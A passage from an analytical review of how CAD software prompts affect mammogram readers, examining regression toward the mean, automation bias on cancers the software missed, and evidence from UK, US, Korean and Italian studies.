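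Out of 1,000 cancers like those in the trial, one of these readers would miss about 253. The software would mark about 110 of those, whereas software with the same overall sensitivity would mark 173 if its misses were unrelated to the reader's. Prompts could therefore help this reader find at most about 110 more cancers, even if the reader accepted every correct prompt, and readers in the trial often did not.

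The same limit applies to any second check, including a second person. If the second reader struggles with the same faint or ambiguous signs as the first, the two will mostly agree on the easy cancers and miss the same hard ones. A check with lower overall sensitivity can be more useful if it finds cancers the first reader misses. Alberdi and colleagues therefore suggested tuning software toward the kinds of cases readers tend to miss, even if its average sensitivity did not improve.

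One table in the 2013 paper counts 45 of the 60 cancers as correctly marked by the software, but the figures for easier and harder cancers add up to only 41. The paper does not explain the difference. The 45 matches the counts from 2005. If it is right, the software's overall miss rate was 25%, and unrelated misses would produce an overlap of only about 6%. The observed 14% would then be even further above chance, so the discrepancy does not weaken the conclusion.

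### Why better software may change little

Strigini and colleagues used invented but realistic numbers to show what the overlap means for a developer. In their example, 90% of the cancers in a screening service are easy and 10% are difficult.

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Software misses | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses when the software is right | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses when the software is wrong | 18% | 90% |

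Readers using this software miss 18.9% of cancers. Cutting the software's misses on easy cancers to a tenth of their current level would lower that figure to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cancers would lower it to 17.1%, even though there are nine times as many easy cancers. Better software helps little on easy cancers because readers do nearly as well when it misses the cancer as when it detects it. If the software never missed a cancer, readers would still miss 16.6%, assuming they responded to prompts as they do now.

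Readers using prompts may miss more of the cancers that the software missed than of those it marked only because some cancers are hard for both. Strigini and colleagues therefore warn against estimating the two miss rates directly from aided readings and treating the gap between them as the software's influence. In the trial, readers with prompts missed 59% of the cancers that the software had missed and 12% of those it had correctly marked, a gap of 47 points. Without prompts, when the software could not have influenced anyone, the figures from Alberdi and colleagues were 57% and 14%, a gap of 43 points. At most about four of the 47 points could therefore be an effect of the prompts.

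### Did wrong prompts cause the loss?

Povyakalo and colleagues think the software's mistakes misled the strong readers. The software missed 11 of the 15 harder cancers, showing either no prompt or only prompts in the wrong place. The strong readers may have taken the lack of a correct prompt as a reason not to recall the woman.

Their own checks do not confirm it. They found no significant effect on the strong readers, either for cancers the software had correctly marked or for those it had missed. Interval cancers were the only subset in which the six readers' sensitivity fell significantly, by 12 points (95% interval 1 to 22). The software had correctly marked nearly half of those cancers.

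The lack of a significant effect does not rule out harm from wrong prompts. The six readers made 66 decisions on harder cancers that the software had missed and 24 on harder cancers that it had marked, so only a very large effect would have been statistically significant in either group.

The fitted estimates are a bigger problem for this explanation. The largest estimated fall, from 70.5% to 27.7%, was on cancers that the software marked correctly. On cancers that it missed, the largest fall was 16 percentage points. If wrong prompts did the damage, strong readers should have lost most on the missed cancers. The larger estimate is for the single best reader and may be very inaccurate, but it counts against this explanation.

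In their 2008 analysis of the same readings, Alberdi and colleagues found a similar pattern for cancerous areas with a correct prompt. They estimated that the most effective 10–20% of readers were less likely to judge these areas suspicious when they could see the prompt. The drop was clearest for areas that about half of readers missed.

That analysis led the researchers to suggest two other causes. Prompts might distract readers who are already good at the task. Or, after seeing many false prompts, these readers might learn to treat a prompt on a doubtful area as a sign that the area is harmless. Either could make a strong reader dismiss a correctly marked cancer. The researchers did not test either idea directly.

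Any explanation also has to account for why the other 44 readers showed no clear loss on the harder cancers. In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues reason that less sensitive readers were very unlikely to recognise these cancers anyway, so any harm must have fallen on the better readers. But without prompts, the 44 less discriminating readers correctly recalled harder cancers 193 times, more than five times the total for the six strong readers. If missing prompts generally led readers not to recall hard cancers, there was plenty of room for that number to fall.

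## Does the difference between strong and weak readers hold up?

The harm to strong readers is much less certain than the small gain for other readers. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the six strongest readers by their unaided scores, then used the same unaided readings as the baseline for measuring the prompts' effect. Some of the fall in these readers' scores would therefore have appeared even if the prompts had done nothing. Later studies that compare readers by training or experience disagree about who benefits most.

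### Six readers, 15 cancers and two cut-offs

Povyakalo and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory. They call the ability cut-off of 0.65 an "ad hoc" separator, and they compared the groups using the same decisions that had suggested it. That comparison can't show that the pattern would recur with other readers, because any chance losses that influenced the choice of cut-off would also be counted in the comparison.

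Slightly different cut-offs would have changed the groups considerably. Ten readers scored between 0.60 and 0.65, so a cut-off of 0.60 would have produced 16 strong readers instead of six. Two of the 15 harder cancers had a difficulty of exactly 0.5, the minimum for that group. Povyakalo and colleagues do not report results for other cut-offs.

If the comparison had been planned in advance, a fall of 14.5 points with an interval of 3.4 to 25.7 would have been fairly strong evidence (p-value about 0.01). But an analyst who makes five independent comparisons will find at least one result like that by chance about one time in 20. Nobody can say how many comparisons the choice of cut-offs allowed here. Taylor and colleagues had already looked in the same data for a difference between able and less able readers and found no evidence of one.

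The interval itself may also be too narrow, because the 90 pairs of decisions behind it come from the same few readers and films and are not independent. Povyakalo and colleagues used simple binomial intervals for the readers' unaided sensitivities, which treat every decision as independent. They don't explain how they calculated the interval for the fall. If they made the same assumption there, a modest correlation of 0.2 between readers' changes on the same cancer would double the variance:

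1 + (6 − 1) × 0.2 = 2

The interval would then be about 1.4 times as wide and would run from a loss of 30 points to a gain of 1. It would be wider still if readers tended to change in the same direction on several cancers.

### Regression toward the mean

Regression toward the mean is the tendency of people picked for extreme scores to score closer to average on a second test. It happens because a score depends partly on skill and partly on luck. People with the highest scores have usually been lucky as well as skilled, and the luck does not carry over to the next test.

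Suppose 50 readers have exactly the same skill, and each has a 30% chance of recalling each of 15 hard cancers. On average they will recall 4.5. The six with the best results will, by luck alone, have recalled about 7.5 each, or half. If those six read the films again, they should recall about 4.5. Their sensitivity would seem to fall by 20 percentage points between two unaided readings of the same films.

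The effect in the UK trial must be weaker than this, because Povyakalo and colleagues ranked readers on all 180 cases and not just on the hard cancers. But the hard cancers still counted toward the ranking. A reader who recalled one extra hard cancer by chance gained 1/60 (0.017) in ability score and 1/15 (nearly 7 percentage points) in baseline sensitivity on hard cancers. This made the reader more likely to rank in the top six and left more room for their sensitivity on hard cancers to fall.

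The published counts show how much of the fall this could explain.

| Readers | Harder cancers recalled |
|---|---|
| Six strongest, unaided | 40.4% (36 of 89) |
| Other 44, unaided | 29.3% (193 of 659) |
| All 50, unaided | 30.6% (229 of 748) |
| Six strongest, aided | about 26% |

If the six readers beat the average sensitivity of 30.6% on these cancers only by luck, their sensitivity should have fallen to about 30.6% even if the prompts did nothing. That drop of 9.8 points is two-thirds of the reported drop and well inside its confidence interval. The remaining 4.7 points are about four recalls out of 90, which could easily be chance.

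It is unlikely that the whole advantage was luck, since some readers really are better than others. But luck need not explain all of it. If L is the share of the advantage that came from luck, then:

expected fall = L × (40.4 − 30.6)

If half the advantage was due to luck, the expected fall would be 4.9 points even if prompts had no effect. If luck accounted for just over a third, the expected fall would be 3.4 points, the lower end of the interval. The interval is therefore consistent with prompts having no effect if a fair amount of the advantage was luck, but not if none of it was.

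The fitted formulas have the same flaw. The unaided formula relates each reader's decisions to an ability score that comes partly from those same decisions, which exaggerates how strongly ability predicts recall. The aided formula relates ability to a separate set of decisions, so it doesn't have this problem. Subtracting one from the other therefore tends to make prompts appear to help low-scoring readers and hinder high-scoring ones, even if they did neither. This may also partly explain why the aided formula had no separate term for ability.

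### The authors' reply

Povyakalo and colleagues found no significant correlation between readers' ability and their unaided sensitivity over all 60 cancers (p = 0.08), and concluded that regression toward the mean had not significantly influenced their results. The argument is that choosing readers for high ability would favour those whose sensitivity scores were high by luck only if ability and sensitivity were correlated.

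A p-value of 0.08 is weak support for that. With 50 readers, it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25. The 95% interval runs from roughly zero to 0.5, so the result is compatible with either no relationship or a substantial one.

The overall correlation between readers' sensitivities and ability scores is also not quite the right thing to test, because differences in recall threshold weaken it without removing the effect of luck. These differences spread out the sensitivities but change the ability scores much less, while a lucky recall of a cancer always raises both.

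The most important comparison is between the six and the other readers on the 15 cancers where the six's sensitivity fell. Without prompts, their sensitivity was 11 points higher than the other readers'. Povyakalo and colleagues report that this difference was not statistically significant, which they consider consistent with the lack of correlation. But if the six were not reliably better on these cancers, more of their 40.4% was probably luck, and the expected fall is closer to the full 9.8 points.

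Even with regression toward the mean, prompts could have caused a real loss of several points. Without a second unaided reading, nobody can tell how much of the readers' scores came from luck and how much from skill.

### The gain, and luck in the difficulty of cancers

The gain of 1.6 points on easier cancers is much less vulnerable to regression to the mean. The 44 readers who made it were almost the whole group of 50, and without prompts they recalled 89.8% of the easier cancers, compared with 90.1% for all 50. Full regression would therefore have raised their sensitivity by only 0.3 points.

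However, a gain made by 44 of the 50 readers is close to an average effect. It suggests that prompts helped most readers slightly on the easier cancers, but it is poor evidence that prompts helped weak readers more than strong ones. The six strongest readers already recalled 92.2% of the easier cancers without prompts. A similar gain among them would be about four recalls in 269, too few to detect.

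Povyakalo and colleagues also sorted the cancers by the unaided readings, which produces regression in the opposite direction. The "hard" cancers were those that readers missed most often, partly through bad luck, so readers should recall slightly more of them the next time. Similarly, they should recall slightly fewer of the "easy" ones. Both changes are opposite to the reported pattern, so the true gain on easy cancers and the true loss on hard ones could each be a little larger than the raw figures.

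The correction is small because each cancer's difficulty is an average of 50 people's decisions, so most of the luck cancels out. Luck accounts for at most 2–3% of the variance, by a rough estimate from the published spread of difficulties. Correcting for it would raise recall of the hard cancers by about one point and lower recall of the easy ones by less than half a point. For easy cancers, this would roughly cancel the 0.3 points from ranking the readers, but for hard ones it would offset only a small part of the possible 9.8 points.

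### The same pattern in a chest X-ray study

A study of chest X-rays shows that this problem can create an apparent link between skill and benefit. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed 140 radiologists' readings of X-rays from 324 patients, with and without AI predictions. The radiologists estimated the probability of each of 15 findings. Error was the distance, on a 0 to 100 scale, between the radiologist's probability and a reference probability. The benefit of AI was the unaided error minus the aided error, so a positive number means AI helped.

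Yu and colleagues first measured unaided error and benefit on the same cases, as the 2013 analysis did. Radiologists with larger unaided errors seemed to benefit more, by about 0.31 points for each extra point of unaided error (p < 0.001).

They then used split sampling, measuring a radiologist's unaided error on one set of cases and the benefit of AI on another, so luck on the first set could no longer affect the measured benefit. The link between unaided error and benefit became too weak to distinguish from chance, and they call the link in the unsplit analysis "hallucinated".

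| Unaided error | Apparent benefit, same cases | Benefit, separate cases |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −1.15 | −0.25 |
| Second lowest | +0.08 | −0.21 |
| Middle | +0.66 | +0.59 |
| Second highest | +0.98 | +0.30 |
| Highest | +0.41 | −0.42 |

The top row resembles the 2013 finding. When Yu and colleagues used the same cases for both measurements, AI seemed to make the most accurate readings clearly worse. When they used separate cases, the estimated harm shrank by more than three-quarters, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.70 to a gain of 0.21. The results changed in the same way for a different measure of accuracy, based on how well radiologists ranked cases with a finding above those without.

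Skill may still make a difference. For three of the 15 findings, including lesions, the less accurate radiologists benefited more even with split sampling, although none of these results remained significant after correction for testing 15 findings. The study also averaged over easy and hard cases, so it did not test whether strong readers are harmed on hard cases alone. Its radiologists saw predicted probabilities, which could affect them differently from prompts. But the study is good evidence that the design of the 2013 analysis can produce a similar pattern even when skill makes no difference.

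Radiologists differed in how much AI helped them. After a correction for measurement error, the half who benefited most improved by an average of 0.47 points, and the other half got worse by 0.36. Yu and colleagues could not predict from unaided accuracy which half a radiologist would fall into.

### Accuracy, experience and specialisation

In studies of who benefits from computer advice, "skill" can mean accuracy in unaided reading, years of experience, or specialisation, such as extra training in breast imaging. A reader may be high on one measure and low on another, so a result about experienced readers is weak evidence about accurate ones.

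In *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, for example, seniority made almost no difference to unaided scores. The 50 junior doctors averaged 593, the 32 intermediate doctors 597 and the 29 senior doctors 599, so comparing junior with senior doctors would hardly have compared weak readers with strong ones. With AI, their averages were 20, 25 and 17 points higher. These similar gains are weak evidence about AI, because everyone read one set of 50 X-rays without it and then a different set with it, and the second set may have been easier.

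Yu and colleagues also tested whether years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools predicted who benefited. None of them did, separately or together. When the researchers used all three to divide the radiologists into two groups, those expected to benefit less gained an average of 0.09 points, and those expected to benefit more gained 0.07.

The evidence from mammography is thinner. In South Korea, Jung, Kang and colleagues tested a version of the ImageChecker for digital mammograms (*Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, 2014). The readers were 13 radiology residents (doctors still in training) and 7 specialised breast radiologists. Each read 100 cases with and without prompts, at least a week apart. The cases included 15 cancers that appeared as masses and 15 as microcalcifications.

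On the masses, the residents improved with prompts and the breast radiologists did not.

| Readers | Sensitivity unaided | Sensitivity aided | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 residents | 63.1% | 68.2% | +10 of 195 |
| 7 breast radiologists | 74.3% | 73.3% | −1 of 105 |
| 3 breast radiologists with 10 or more years' experience | 68.9% | 75.6% | +3 of 45 |
| 4 breast radiologists with less than 10 years' experience | 78.3% | 71.7% | −4 of 60 |

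The last two rows divide the seven breast radiologists by experience. With prompts, those with less than 10 years' experience found four fewer cancers and the more experienced ones found three more, the opposite of what we would expect if prompts mainly helped inexperienced readers. The two groups that improved, the residents and the more experienced breast radiologists, had lower starting scores than the less experienced breast radiologists, who got worse.

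This pattern should appear if prompts help weak readers and hinder strong ones. Regression toward the mean would also produce it, because the starting score of three or four people on 15 cancers is largely luck. We can't separate the two explanations with these results, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

The answer also depends on the measure. Over all 100 cases, prompts raised the residents' sensitivity from 75.4% to 78.0% but lowered their specificity from 73.3% to 69.6%, so the sum of the two minus one went from 0.49 to 0.48. The breast radiologists improved on both, and their combined figure rose from 0.52 to 0.58. The residents therefore seem to have benefited more on masses alone, and the breast radiologists more over all cases. Part of the change in the residents' results may be that they became more willing to call any case suspicious.

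Jung and colleagues concluded that dedicated breast radiologists could use CAD more efficiently than residents. They note that several earlier studies found larger gains among less expert readers. In one of these, by Sohns and colleagues, students gained most, followed by residents and breast imaging fellows. Students start with much lower accuracy, so they have more room to improve.

### General radiologists and breast specialists

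Much larger numbers come from routine screening in the United States, where the company DeepHealth introduced an AI system at 109 sites. *Multistage AI-Driven Workflow Improves General Radiologist Screening Mammography Performance* (McCabe, Louis and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract, compares 60 general radiologists with 35 radiologists who had fellowship training in breast or women's imaging, using data from 577,742 screening mammograms. The full paper appeared in the journal *Radiology* in July 2026, and *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports its main results.

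| Cancers detected per 1,000 exams (adjusted) | Before | With AI workflow | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General radiologists | 3.76 | 4.99 | +1.23 |
| Breast specialists | 4.47 | 4.76 | +0.29 (not significant) |

Before the change, the specialists detected significantly more cancers than the general radiologists (p = 0.027). Afterwards the difference was not significant (p = 0.53). The general radiologists' recall rate rose from 9.06% to 10.4%. For every 1,000 women, they recalled about 13 more and detected 1.2 more cancers, or one extra cancer for every 11 extra recalls.

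A significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in the other do not show that the gains differ. Judging by the figures, they probably do, but the evidence is not strong. If the two periods are independent, a rough comparison of the gap between the groups before and after gives a p-value of about 0.04.

Regression toward the mean is unlikely to explain the difference, because the researchers grouped radiologists by training, not by earlier detection rates, and the groups were large enough for individual luck to average out. The comparison is therefore better evidence than the 2013 analysis for the claim that computer help can benefit one kind of reader more than another.

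But the specialists had this advantage despite having less experience, with a median of 11 years compared with 19 for the general radiologists, according to Hall. A trial that measured skill by experience would have put many of the general radiologists in the stronger group.

The study also tested more than marks on an image. Louis, Wakelin and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*, describe how the system worked in the same deployment:

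1. The software drew boxes around suspicious areas and gave each exam one of four levels of suspicion.
2. The radiologist decided whether to recall the woman.
3. If the radiologist did not recall her but the software's suspicion was above a set threshold, the exam went to a breast imaging specialist.
4. If this specialist agreed with the software, the radiologist received the specialist's comments and made the final decision.

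About 8% of exams had this extra review by a specialist. A general radiologist could therefore detect a cancer because of a box, the suspicion level, or the specialist's finding. The general radiologists' gain might have come largely from specialist help, and the published comparison cannot separate that help from the effect of the software's output. The extra review would also add less for radiologists who were already specialists. Radiologists knew about the review, which McCabe and colleagues suggest may have influenced how often they recalled women.

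The study compared different women in two periods, September 2021 to May 2022 and, after two months of training, August to December 2022. Radiologists in both periods could use older, non-AI CAD, so the earlier figures don't measure unaided reading. The researchers adjusted for characteristics of the women and radiologists, but other changes between the two periods could still have affected the results. They also had no data on interval cancers, so the results show how many cancers radiologists detected but not how many they missed.

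DeepHealth had a commercial interest in the result. McCabe works for the company, as do seven of the nine people who wrote the paper by Louis and colleagues. DeepHealth is part of RadNet, which provides outpatient imaging, according to The ASCO Post's *Large AI Breast Cancer Screening Trial Increases Detection Rate*. In the company's announcement, *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients*, Axente (2026) presents the gain as a way to give more women access to specialist-level detection. An independent trial that randomly assigned women to reading with or without the system would be much more convincing.

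A Korean study suggests that specialists can benefit too. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)* (Chang, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) reports that breast radiologists detected 13.8% more cancers with AI, and their recall rate did not rise. According to *The AI-STREAM Study*, the radiologists read the mammograms of 24,543 women first without AI and then with it. Because they read the same mammograms both times, differences between women can't explain the gain, but a second look without AI might also have found some of the extra cancers. The researchers tested general radiologists only in a separate simulation, and people may read differently when no patient depends on the answer. Any difference between their gain and the specialists' could therefore come from the setting rather than the type of reader.

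### What a decisive test needs

Before running a new study, researchers could reanalyze the UK trial's existing data. They could rank the 50 readers using half of the cases, measure the effect of prompts on the other half, then swap the halves and average the results. Yu and colleagues used this method, called split sampling. If the six readers ranked strongest on each half still lost sensitivity with prompts on hard cancers in the other half, regression toward the mean could not explain the loss.

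Povyakalo and colleagues analysed only sensitivity with prompts, so the normal cases could provide another check. If luck put the six readers at the top, their specificity should also have been lucky, and they should have recalled more healthy women the next time. If prompts made them stricter, they should have recalled fewer. Only a fall in recalls would suggest that their threshold had changed, in which case the stricter threshold that made them miss some cancers would also have reduced false alarms.

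A new trial should first test readers' ability separately, then have each reader read the same cases twice without prompts and once with them, in random order. Researchers would compare the two unaided readings to see how often readers change their decisions under the same conditions, then compare that with the difference between aided and unaided reading. If they have to rank readers within the trial, they can use one unaided reading for the ranking and the other as the baseline. Luck in the ranking would then affect neither the baseline nor the aided reading, and any remaining difference between them would be an effect of the prompts.

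It would also need far more decisions by strong readers on hard cancers. Suppose that three in ten such decisions change from one reading to the next. To have an 80% chance of detecting a given fall in sensitivity at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent pairs of decisions must be about:

n = 7.84 × 0.3 / (fall)²

Detecting a fall of 14.5 points requires about 110 pairs, slightly more than the 90 in the UK trial. Detecting a fall of 5 points, which would still matter in screening, requires about 940. If correlations between decisions by the same reader or on the same cancer doubled the variance, detecting the 5-point fall would require nearly 1,900 pairs, or 40 strong readers each reading 47 hard cancers. Strong readers made up 12% of those in the UK trial, so researchers would have to test more than 300 people to find 40 by the same standard. It would be more practical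 to recruit readers of all abilities and estimate how the effect changes with ability, as long as the researchers fix the method of analysis before they see the results.

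## What happens to the cancers that the software misses?

When the software missed a cancer, readers who could see its output were much less likely to recall the woman than other readers who saw only the films. Alberdi and colleagues found this in two linked experiments in 2004. The difference was largest for unmarked cancers, which readers recalled 21% of the time with the software's output and 46% without it. But the aided readers also recalled fewer healthy women and somewhat fewer of the cancers that the software had marked correctly, so missing prompts can explain only part of the difference.

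### A set of cases full of software misses

The UK trial contained too few software misses to show how they affect readers. Its cases came in three sets of 60, each with only one or two unmarked cancers. The City group therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases, half of them cancers, to learn how likely a reader is to make a mistake when the software has failed. The cases came from a collection that R2 had used to train the software.

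The researchers wanted readers to see the new set as a continuation of the trial, so they kept the number of correctly marked cancers close to what readers had seen before. They also added cancers that the software had missed.

| Cases | Each trial set | New set |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked cancers | 11–13 | 10 |
| Incorrectly marked cancers | 2–5 | 11 |
| Unmarked cancers | 1–2 | 9 |
| Marked normal cases | 29–34 | 12 |
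| Unmarked normal cases | 6–11 | 18 |

The software missed 20 of the 30 cancers, or two-thirds. That is the figure in the paper's methods section and table of cases, but the share in its abstract is 50%. The figures for the normal cases also conflict. The software's specificity on this set is 27% in the text, but 18 unmarked cases out of 30 would make it 60%.

Twenty readers in Study 1 read the set once, with prompts. All had taken part in the trial, and nobody told them that the software would do much worse this time. Their average sensitivity was 52%, compared with 76% for aided readers in the trial, and the lowest scorer recalled 27% of the cancers.

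The missing prompts might have misled the readers, or the films might have been hard for anyone to read. The researchers had not planned an unaided comparison, so they added Study 2, in which 19 other readers read the same films without prompts. Their average sensitivity was 68%.

| Share of women recalled | Aided (Study 1) | Unaided (Study 2) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked cancers | 81% | 90% | −9 |
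| Incorrectly marked cancers | 53% | 66% | −13 |
| Unmarked cancers | 21% | 46% | −25 |
| All cancers | 52% | 68% | −16 |
| Marked normal cases | 8% | 13% | −5 |
| Unmarked normal cases | 6% | 12% | −6 |

The differences were statistically significant for all cancers combined, for both kinds of missed cancer and for unmarked normal cases, but not for correctly marked cancers or marked normal cases. These tests compare the scores of two groups of readers, so they suggest that the differences would recur if other readers saw the same films. They are a poor guide to other films, because only nine of the cancers were unmarked.

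Aided readers rarely recalled most of those nine cancers. One was recalled by 16 of the 20 readers, but seven others were each recalled by two or fewer. Two cancers that no aided reader recalled were recalled by six and four of the 19 unaided readers, respectively.

The conference abstract *Automation Bias in Medical Decision Making* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) gives different figures for unmarked cancers, 46% for aided readers and 88% for unaided ones. In the full paper, both figures are for unaided readers, who made correct decisions on 46% of unmarked cancers and 88% of unmarked normal cases, so the abstract probably has two columns mixed up. The correct figures for unmarked cancers are 21% for aided readers and 46% for unaided ones.

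### Six cancers that may have been invisible

Some of the cancers may not have been visible on the films. To check, the researchers asked six experienced readers from Study 2 to look at the 30 cancers again, knowing where each one was. These judges estimated how many readers would recall each cancer, and their estimates correlated well with the results of Study 2 (0.84). For seven of the cancers, at least half of the judges expected few or no readers to recall the woman. In five of these seven, at least two judges could not see the cancer even with a magnifying glass.

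Alberdi and colleagues judged that six cancers were probably undetectable by mammography. The software left four unmarked and marked the other two in the wrong place. Without these six, the gap between the groups was smaller but still significant.

| Share of women recalled | Aided | Unaided |
|---|---|---|
| 9 incorrectly marked cancers | 55% | 67% |
| 5 unmarked cancers | 33% | 54% |
| All 24 remaining cancers | 61% | 73% |

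Excluding the six cancers is not obviously right. Subtracting the second set of results from the first shows that unaided readers recalled these women about 45% of the time, compared with about 12% for women without cancer. Either some of the six cancers were visible after all, or something else on the films looked suspicious. The judges rated most of these films as dense and technically poor, which might have led readers to recall the women.

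Aided readers recalled the same six women only about 19% of the time, so leaving these women out removes some of the largest differences between the groups. The smaller gap is the safer estimate of how many visible cancers aided readers failed to recall, but for unmarked cancers it is based on only five cases.

### Stricter readers or misleading prompts?

The two groups could have differed even without prompts. The researchers designed Study 2 after seeing the results of Study 1, so they could not assign readers to the groups at random. Radiologists made up 12 of the 20 aided readers but 6 of the 19 unaided ones. In the UK trial, radiologists and radiographers did not differ significantly in unaided sensitivity, so this imbalance probably does not explain why the aided group found fewer cancers. But individual readers vary a good deal in how readily they recall patients, and the aided group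 might by chance have included more readers who recall less readily.

The results for normal cases suggest that aided readers had a stricter threshold for recall, since they recalled fewer women in every category of case. Signal detection theory can separate strictness from the ability to tell cancers from normal cases. It assumes that cancers arouse more suspicion on average than normal cases, but that the two ranges overlap.

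The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. A reader who becomes stricter moves the threshold and leaves d′ unchanged. A reader who gets worse at telling cancers from normal cases has a lower d′. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of case, then:

d′ = z(share of cancers recalled) − z(share of normal cases recalled)

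Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%.

Pooling the rows of the results table, aided readers recalled 52.7% of cancers and 6.8% of normal cases. Unaided readers recalled 68.0% and 12.4%. So:

Aided: d′ = 0.068 − (−1.491) = 1.56

Unaided: d′ = 0.468 − (−1.155) = 1.62

The two d′ values are almost the same. If the unaided readers had kept their d′ of 1.62 but recalled as few healthy women as the aided readers did, they would have recalled about 55% of the cancers instead of 68%. That 13-point drop is close to the 15-point gap between the groups, so a stricter threshold could account for nearly all of the overall loss.

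Separating the cases by whether they had any prompt changes the picture.

| Cases | d′ aided | d′ unaided |
|---|---|---|
| 33 with at least one prompt | 1.83 | 1.88 |
| 27 with no prompt | 0.75 | 1.07 |
| All 60 | 1.56 | 1.62 |

Aided and unaided readers were about equally able to tell cancers from normal cases among the cases the software had marked, but aided readers were worse at this among unmarked cases. Greater strictness alone would have lowered the unaided readers' recall of unmarked cancers from 46% to about 32%, but the aided readers recalled only 21%. The remaining 11-point difference is the part of the result most consistent with harm from missing prompts.

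These calculations are rough because they pool readers with different thresholds and films of very different difficulty, and they assume the curves have equal widths, which may not be true. Without the six doubtful cancers, d′ on unmarked cases is 1.11 for aided readers and 1.28 for unaided readers, a difference about half as large as the earlier one.

The paper's text gives average specificities of 90% for aided readers and 86% for unaided readers, lower than the 93% and 88% that its tables imply. The paper does not explain the difference. The text's figures give a d′ over all cases of 1.33 aided and 1.55 unaided. On these figures, the stricter threshold accounts for only about half of the lost recalls, and the aided readers look less able overall.

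The software could have caused the stricter threshold. The six-point gap on unmarked normal cases matches the fall that prompts produced in the trial, so blank prompt sheets probably made readers stricter. But false recalls of marked normal cases did not fall in the trial, whereas here the aided group's rate was five points lower. There is also no obvious reason for correct prompts to lower the recall of cancers from 90% to 81%. Those two results seem more likely to reflect differences between the groups, or chance.

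Existing data could help to settle this. All 20 aided readers and 11 of the 19 unaided readers had read the trial's 180 cases without prompts. If the aided group was already stricter than the unaided group in those readings, the prompts did not cause all of the difference. The 2004 paper does not report this comparison.

For cancers that the software missed, figures from Alberdi and colleagues show a loss of only about 2 points with prompts in the trial, compared with about 18 points (from 57% to 39%) in the two experiments. The trial is the cleaner comparison because each reader served as their own control, but it is a weaker test of blank sheets because most of its missed cancers had prompts elsewhere on the films.

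### Trust learned from a better tool

A critic could object that the experiment misled the readers. They had learned in the trial that the software was sensitive, but in the new set it correctly marked only a third of the cancers. In the trial sets, one or two of the 7 to 13 unmarked cases were cancers, compared with 9 of 27 in the new set. Readers who trusted a blank sheet as much as the trial had justified would have made far more mistakes than before, without being careless.

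Some readers did not notice that the software was performing worse. Ten of the 20 aided readers completed a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial, and eight thought the cases were as easy or easier. Five found the prompts more useful than before, because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones.

Alberdi and colleagues accept that expectations may have shaped the result. They did not tell readers about the software's poor performance because a warning would have changed how readers behaved. They also point out that both groups read the same films, so an unrealistic number of cancers is unlikely to explain the difference between them. But only the aided group could experience the software's misses, so the number of misses could still have contributed to the difference. Their broader defence is that the experiment shows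 one way prompts can do harm, whether or not it happens to the same extent in a clinic.

The objection limits what the percentages mean more than it undermines the finding. A reader in routine screening would also have learned to trust a sensitive tool, and would have little reason to lose that trust because they would see far fewer software misses. Whether readers then search less carefully or dismiss something they have seen is a separate question.

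Relying on a blank sheet may be a reasonable policy on average. Suppose 80 of 10,000 women have cancer, and the software misses eight of the cancers and gives four of those eight women a blank sheet. If the recall rate for such women fell from 46% to 21%, readers would miss one more of the four cancers. About 3,570 healthy women would also have blank sheets. Gilbert and colleagues found that readers with prompts recalled 2% of such healthy women. If the blank sheets had halved that rate from 4%, as the two experiments suggest, about 70 healthy women would avoid an unnecessary recall. These inputs come from different studies and one very artificial experiment, so the ratio of 70 to 1 is only an illustration, but it shows how relying on blank sheets could seem sensible to a reader day after day and still delay a woman's diagnosis.

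### The same radiologists with and without prompts

A later American study avoided the problem of comparing two groups. Stephen Taplin and colleagues at Group Health Cooperative, a health care system in Seattle, had 19 radiologists read the mammograms of 341 women twice, with and without CAD, in sessions six months apart. According to Patient Care Online's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer*, 114 of the women stayed free of cancer for two years, 114 developed it within a year of the mammogram and 113 developed it the following year.

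Medical Xpress' *Technology can't replace doctors' judgment in reading mammograms* (2006) reports that the researchers drew the women at random from a screened population. They did not pick cancers known to be visible, so the cancers were more like those in routine screening than the ones R2 supplied, although two-thirds of the women in the test had cancer.

| Share of women recalled | Unaided | Aided |
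|---|---|---|
| All cancers found within a year | 63.2% | 62.0% |
| Cancers the software marked | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| Visible cancers it did not mark | 37.4% | 30.1% |
| Women without cancer | 28% | 25% |

Prompts hardly changed the recall of cancers that the software marked, but recall of those it didn't mark fell by about 7 points. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant, and the pattern was similar for cancers that appeared in the second year.

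With CAD, the radiologists again recalled fewer healthy women, so they may simply have become stricter. By the same rough calculation as before, a general increase in strictness large enough to lower false recalls from 28% to 25% would have lowered the recall of marked cancers to about 80% and of unmarked cancers to about 34%. The radiologists recalled more of the marked cancers than that and fewer of the unmarked ones. Their decisions therefore seem to have followed the software's output both when it marked a cancer and when it didn't, which a general change in strictness can't explain.

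Of the studies of older CAD that compare aided with unaided reading, this one provides the most convincing evidence that missing prompts do harm. The effect appears smaller than in the two British experiments but larger than in the UK trial. Taplin thought the radiologists "may have been deferring to CAD", and he and his colleagues recommended training readers to look for signs that CAD tends to miss, such as masses, asymmetries and distortions of normal tissue.

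By contrast, radiologists in an Italian experiment recalled more of the women with cancer when they used prompts, even though the software missed nearly half of the cancers. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 earlier mammograms, 31 of them from women who later had an interval cancer. The radiologists recalled 42.1% of these 31 women with prompts and 32.2% without them, and 17 of the 19 radiologists improved.

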